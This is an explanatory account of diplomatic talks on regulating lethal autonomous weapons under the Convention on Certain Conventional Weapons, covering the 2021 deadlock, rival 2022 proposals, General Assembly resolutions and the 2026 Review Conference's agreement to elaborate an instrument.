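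China's definition narrows the ban further. In 2022 China proposed an instrument, modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, to ban weapons with all five characteristics. An army could therefore escape the ban by fitting an off-switch. A weapon that kills regardless of its target violates the rule of distinction, so existing law already forbids its use. The protocol would make that prohibition explicit and perhaps stigmatise such weapons, but it would leave national governments to regulate almost everything that armies are likely to build.

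France and Germany took a middle position with their political declaration, which some supporters saw as a step towards a treaty. By 2021 the two countries had moved towards a two-tier approach. Drawing on their proposal, the chair suggested prohibiting "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that levels of autonomy could mark the boundary between the two categories, the same difficulty the group had noted in 2018.

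On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules that did not depend on such levels. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and circumstances of use. Under these rules, the defence gun in the illustration would probably remain lawful, but the loitering munition would probably be unlawful unless someone could supervise it and call it off.

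According to Bruun, Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported proposals to limit targets to military objects, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether such limits were legally feasible. IHL generally allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, so a rule against autonomous attacks on people would change the law rather than just clarify it.

### Does IHL already require a human judgement?

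Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued in 2021 that compliance with IHL requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. No sensor can measure whether civilian harm is "excessive" compared with a military advantage. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks may be lawful and even improve compliance.

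IHL requires more than a lawful result. The people who plan and decide on attacks must take precautions to protect civilians, and a commander who ignored this duty would break the law even if the attack hit only tanks. The United States accepted much of this in its papers. It denied that a weapon must make legal determinations, but wrote in its 2018 paper on human–machine interaction that the commander must make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require.

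The disagreement is therefore mainly about how early and how general that judgement can be. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) set out how a commander could lawfully activate a weapon without knowing which targets it would attack. The commander would intend to attack only a class of military targets, rely on tests showing that the weapon recognises them, and judge that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Users of anti-tank mines already do this. Some delegations replied that the judgement must be made reasonably close to the time of the attack.

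Suppose the commander launches the loitering munition over a road with no civilians on it. Forty minutes later, a bus stops beside a tank and the munition dives. The American approach asks whether the commander's assessment at launch was reasonable and whether someone could feasibly have monitored the weapon. Under the Austrian approach, the problem is that nobody weighed the harm of this particular attack. Additional Protocol I supports the Austrian side to some extent, because it requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. That duty seems to depend on someone monitoring the attack, but the rule does not explicitly require monitoring.

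IHL thus requires human judgement but does not specify how long a single judgement remains valid or how large an area it can cover. Austria's case for a new rule is therefore stronger than its reading of the existing ones. The American comparison with mines also supports a new rule, because states wrote a CCW protocol with specific restrictions on mines rather than leaving them to the general law.

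## The deadlock of 2021 and 2022 and what followed

The parties expected the group to agree on recommendations for a framework on autonomous weapons in time for the Sixth Review Conference, due in December 2021. The group had 20 days to write them, the maximum under the 2019 compromise and more than in any previous year. Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired three sessions, the first in August and the last in December. Delegations also held an online exchange in June, and most of them attended a seminar that France organised in November.

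### Pecsteen's paper

Pecsteen let delegations talk for most of the first week. On Friday 6 August he circulated a paper of "draft elements", which drew together governments' proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further versions dated 9 August and 20 September, and a 29 September addendum on ethics.

The paper's main idea, inspired by France and Germany, was to separate "fully" autonomous weapons, which states would ban, from "partially" autonomous ones. The loitering munition in the earlier illustration shows why several delegations doubted that this would work. Nobody can recall it after launch, which suggests full autonomy, but a commander chooses when and where to launch it.

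Other delegations thought the paper went too far. On 9 August Sri Lanka (2021) noted that some of them wanted to base the discussion on the eleven principles of 2019. Campaigners thought the paper did not go far enough. Article 36 (2021) welcomed it as a basis for the second week's talks, but objected that Pecsteen had not clearly called for a legal response or acknowledged a need to prohibit weapons that target people.

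The two-tier approach still gained support. Bruun describes an emerging consensus that states should regulate autonomous weapons according to how forces use them, and prohibit those that forces cannot use in compliance with IHL. The prohibition adds little to existing law, because using such a weapon is already illegal. The group did not agree on two proposals that went further, which would have prohibited weapons that are "inherently unpredictable" and weapons that people cannot keep under meaningful human control. A government could therefore favour "prohibitions and regulations" in 2021 without accepting any prohibition beyond existing law.

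Much of the pressure for more came from a new cross-regional alliance. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay started it as the Group of 6, and by the end of the year seven more parties had joined, including Argentina, Nigeria and Palestine. This Group of 13 wanted the recommendations to mention that algorithmic targeting could amplify social bias and so make it harder to tell civilians from combatants. Russia and the United States thought it was too early to include this point. Delegations also considered a compendium of the existing IHL rules that apply to these weapons. Palestine and the Philippines feared it would give the impression that existing rules were enough. India found the passage on weapon reviews too prescriptive and said reviews were a national matter.

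### The December session

For the last session, which opened on 2 December, Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration based on the substance of his paper and give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

India, Turkey and the United States called the declaration premature. They said it went too far and did not use language that states had already agreed, such as that of the Guiding Principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration merely repeating the principles would ignore the progress since 2019. Several of its supporters wanted it only as a step towards a treaty, which probably made it less attractive to governments that opposed one.

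Most delegations supported a broader mandate, but they disagreed about the word "instrument". The Group of 13 and the African Group wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States objected that "instrument" already implied a preference for binding rules. Russia rejected the broader mandate and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

Pecsteen urged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording loose enough for each government to read in its own way. He issued revised drafts on 6 and 7 December and a final one on 8 December, the last day. By then the agreed text had shrunk to a few paragraphs. According to Digital Watch, the report listed the options that delegations had presented, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures. It also recorded that the group had found no consensus on how to reflect its discussions, and it made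 no recommendation on the next mandate.

The passages that Pecsteen had meant for the declaration went into an annex as a chairperson's summary, which did not commit any government. Gill had also attached a summary in 2018, but alongside conclusions that the group had adopted, whereas in 2021 the summary contained nearly all the substance. Even though the summary committed no one, Russia submitted a working paper on its status, which UNODA lists among the year's documents.

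### The Sixth Review Conference

The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December under Yann Hwang of France. One of its committees took up the mandate that the group had failed to recommend. Delegations worked out a compromise in closed consultations and discussed it in public on 16 December. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reports that almost every delegation that spoke regretted the compromise's lack of ambition.

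Under the new mandate, the group was to discuss governments' proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus. The mandate left out the word "development", which Russia had resisted in 2019, and Pecsteen's "instrument". Supporters of a treaty obtained one phrase that let the group take into account "the example of existing protocols", which gave them grounds to propose a draft protocol of their own. Most delegations wanted 15 or 20 days of meetings in 2022 but got ten.

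Austria said it was not convinced that something was better than nothing, and warned that such a broad mandate could drag out the talks. Palestine argued that delay favours the states developing the weapons. The American delegation answered that disappointment is different from failure, and that multilateral diplomacy means continuing to work until everyone agrees. That fairly describes how the CCW added its earlier protocols, but the argument is less persuasive from a delegation that had just helped to stop a non-binding declaration.

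On 17 December 2021, the final day of the Sixth CCW Review Conference, sixteen states jointly protested the process in a statement delivered by Switzerland (2021). Bruun dates the protest to 8 December, the last day of the expert group, but in the statement the sixteen describe the group's work as having ended "last week", and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists it among the final day's concluding remarks.

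The sixteen states said that nobody should abuse the "consensus practice" and that states should invoke it "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". Later accounts describe the statement as using the word "veto", but it did not. The sixteen also conceded that consensus on which weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet". The signatories included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, but also Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, so frustration had spread well beyond the campaigners' usual allies.

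### Who prevented agreement?

Bruun singles out Russia, whose opposition many delegations considered a significant obstacle. Acheson blames the United States, Russia and "a handful of others", and adds that Russia objected at the Review Conference even to a mention of Pecsteen's summary.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if the declaration and the mandate are considered separately. At least four governments opposed the declaration as drafted: India, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Even without Russia, the other three could have blocked it. Russia mattered more in the dispute over the mandate, where it opposed any change and had little support except from India. The United States would apparently have accepted a broader mandate, provided that the wording did not point towards a treaty.

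According to Bruun, the United Kingdom and Japan warned against regulating too early, as did Australia, France, Israel and South Korea. These governments would probably have opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But there is little sign that they would have refused Pecsteen's milder package, and a state that argues against a proposal has not necessarily blocked it. Under consensus, a reluctant government can stay quiet while another objects, so the public record may understate how many shared Russia's position.

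### The interrupted session of 2022

On 11 February 2022 the parties appointed Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil as chair by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects in writing before a deadline. The first session opened on 7 March, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The group could not do formal work because it had not adopted an agenda, so it met informally from 9 to 11 March. Delegations could exchange views in these meetings but not take decisions.

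The group adopted its agenda only on 25 July, the first day of the second session. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) gives these dates but does not explain the delay. A Russian objection is the most likely reason, since Russia opposed civil society's presence at the July session and later blocked the agenda of the 2026 Review Conference.

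Damico held three rounds of informal meetings in the months in between. The last, on 27 and 29 June, covered risk assessment and reduction, and good practice in human–machine interaction (Varella and Pytlak, 2022, *Building a foundation to protect humanity*). The meetings kept discussion going, but the group could adopt conclusions only at the formal session.

### Rival proposals

Delegations had prepared more concrete texts than in any earlier year. The proposals differed first in what legal force they would have.

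| Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Protocol VI | Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay | A sixth CCW protocol, binding on states that consent to it | New binding rules, with human control at their centre |
| European working paper | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Left open | Two tiers: outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control, and regulate the others under IHL |
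| Principles and good practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States | Non-binding | Restate existing law and recommend national measures for complying with it |

Eleven members of the Group of 13 put forward the draft protocol, the only one of the three proposals that would have created new treaty obligations. Its weakness was that none of the leading military powers sponsored it, and they could have declined to join even if the CCW had adopted it.

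The European paper proposed a compromise. It would prohibit only weapons beyond all human control, which few armed forces would want. That made the paper easier to accept, but it left most of the difficult questions to the second tier, the regulations. The loitering munition would probably fall in that tier, because a commander launches it within a chain of command, and whether it could be used would depend on what the regulations required.

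The proposal from the American-led group of six would have changed the least. A state could follow the good practices through its own testing, training and weapon reviews, and no one outside could enforce them. But the sponsors included several countries with advanced arms industries, and practices such countries adopt can affect weapons sooner than a treaty they refuse to join.

Most of the protocol's sponsors also joined a separate paper by 23 parties, including Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland. Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) developed ideas the two countries had presented with Brazil in August 2021. The United Kingdom proposed a document on how IHL applies to these weapons, much like the previous year's compendium. China and Russia each submitted their own papers.

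### What survived in the July report

The group discussed the proposals on 25 July and part of 26 July. It spent the rest of the week on its report, whose conclusions fill four paragraphs.

One paragraph reduces the proposals to a list of options: binding instruments, a non-binding instrument, clarity on existing obligations, prohibition and regulation on the basis of international humanitarian law, and no further legal measures. The group did not rank the options or endorse any of them. The conclusions mention neither "human control" nor "human–machine interaction", so they contain less on the central dispute than the 2019 principles.

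In the most definite paragraph, the group recognised that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that involve these weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. But these rules already applied, and the paragraph, like the principles, leaves responsibility for accidental deaths unresolved.

The group recommended almost the same mandate for the following year, except that it should now "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Reaching Critical Will reported that one delegation used up time on the last evening to prevent changes to the "bland text".

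### Austria and the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can stop a resolution there. On 21 October 2022, Austria delivered a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee. France, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it, according to the Arms Control Association, and continued to support the Geneva group.

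Austria won such broad support by avoiding the hardest questions. The statement supports a combination of prohibitions and regulations, a phrase that by then could mean very different things. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* treats the political dynamics as more significant than the wording. Austria had shown that it could assemble a large coalition, including some of the sceptics, outside the CCW.

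Austria next led General Assembly resolution 78/241 of December 2023, under which the Secretary-General collected governments' views. Russia insisted in its reply that the CCW was the best place for the subject. Its preference is understandable, since it can block a decision in Geneva but would have only one vote in New York. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, however, and none of these opened treaty negotiations.

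The pressure from New York coincided with a stronger mandate in Geneva. In November 2023 the CCW parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that UN (2025) documents repeat. The mandate now included the word "instrument", which the United States had resisted in 2021, but the phrase "without prejudging its nature" met the American objection.

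The group worked on these elements for three years in a draft that delegates called the "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), as the campaign is now called. Later that year, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference (UN, 2026).

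### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the conference in November 2026 with a proposal to start negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the treaty's 128 parties as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports from the closed meetings is second-hand. He writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. The proposal then was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, and on Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed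 able to explain.

Supporters of a treaty made further concessions during the night. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

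The parties gave themselves until 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). CNA's report of the same title (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia. Løvold's account of the last hours gives Russia the larger role. However, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report that names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

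Officials were more positive than campaigners. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting. The positive view has some merit, because the group's task in 2021 was to elaborate "possible measures" and it now has to produce a single instrument by a fixed date.

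The instrument may still be a code of conduct. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* that the conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The group will make that recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it.
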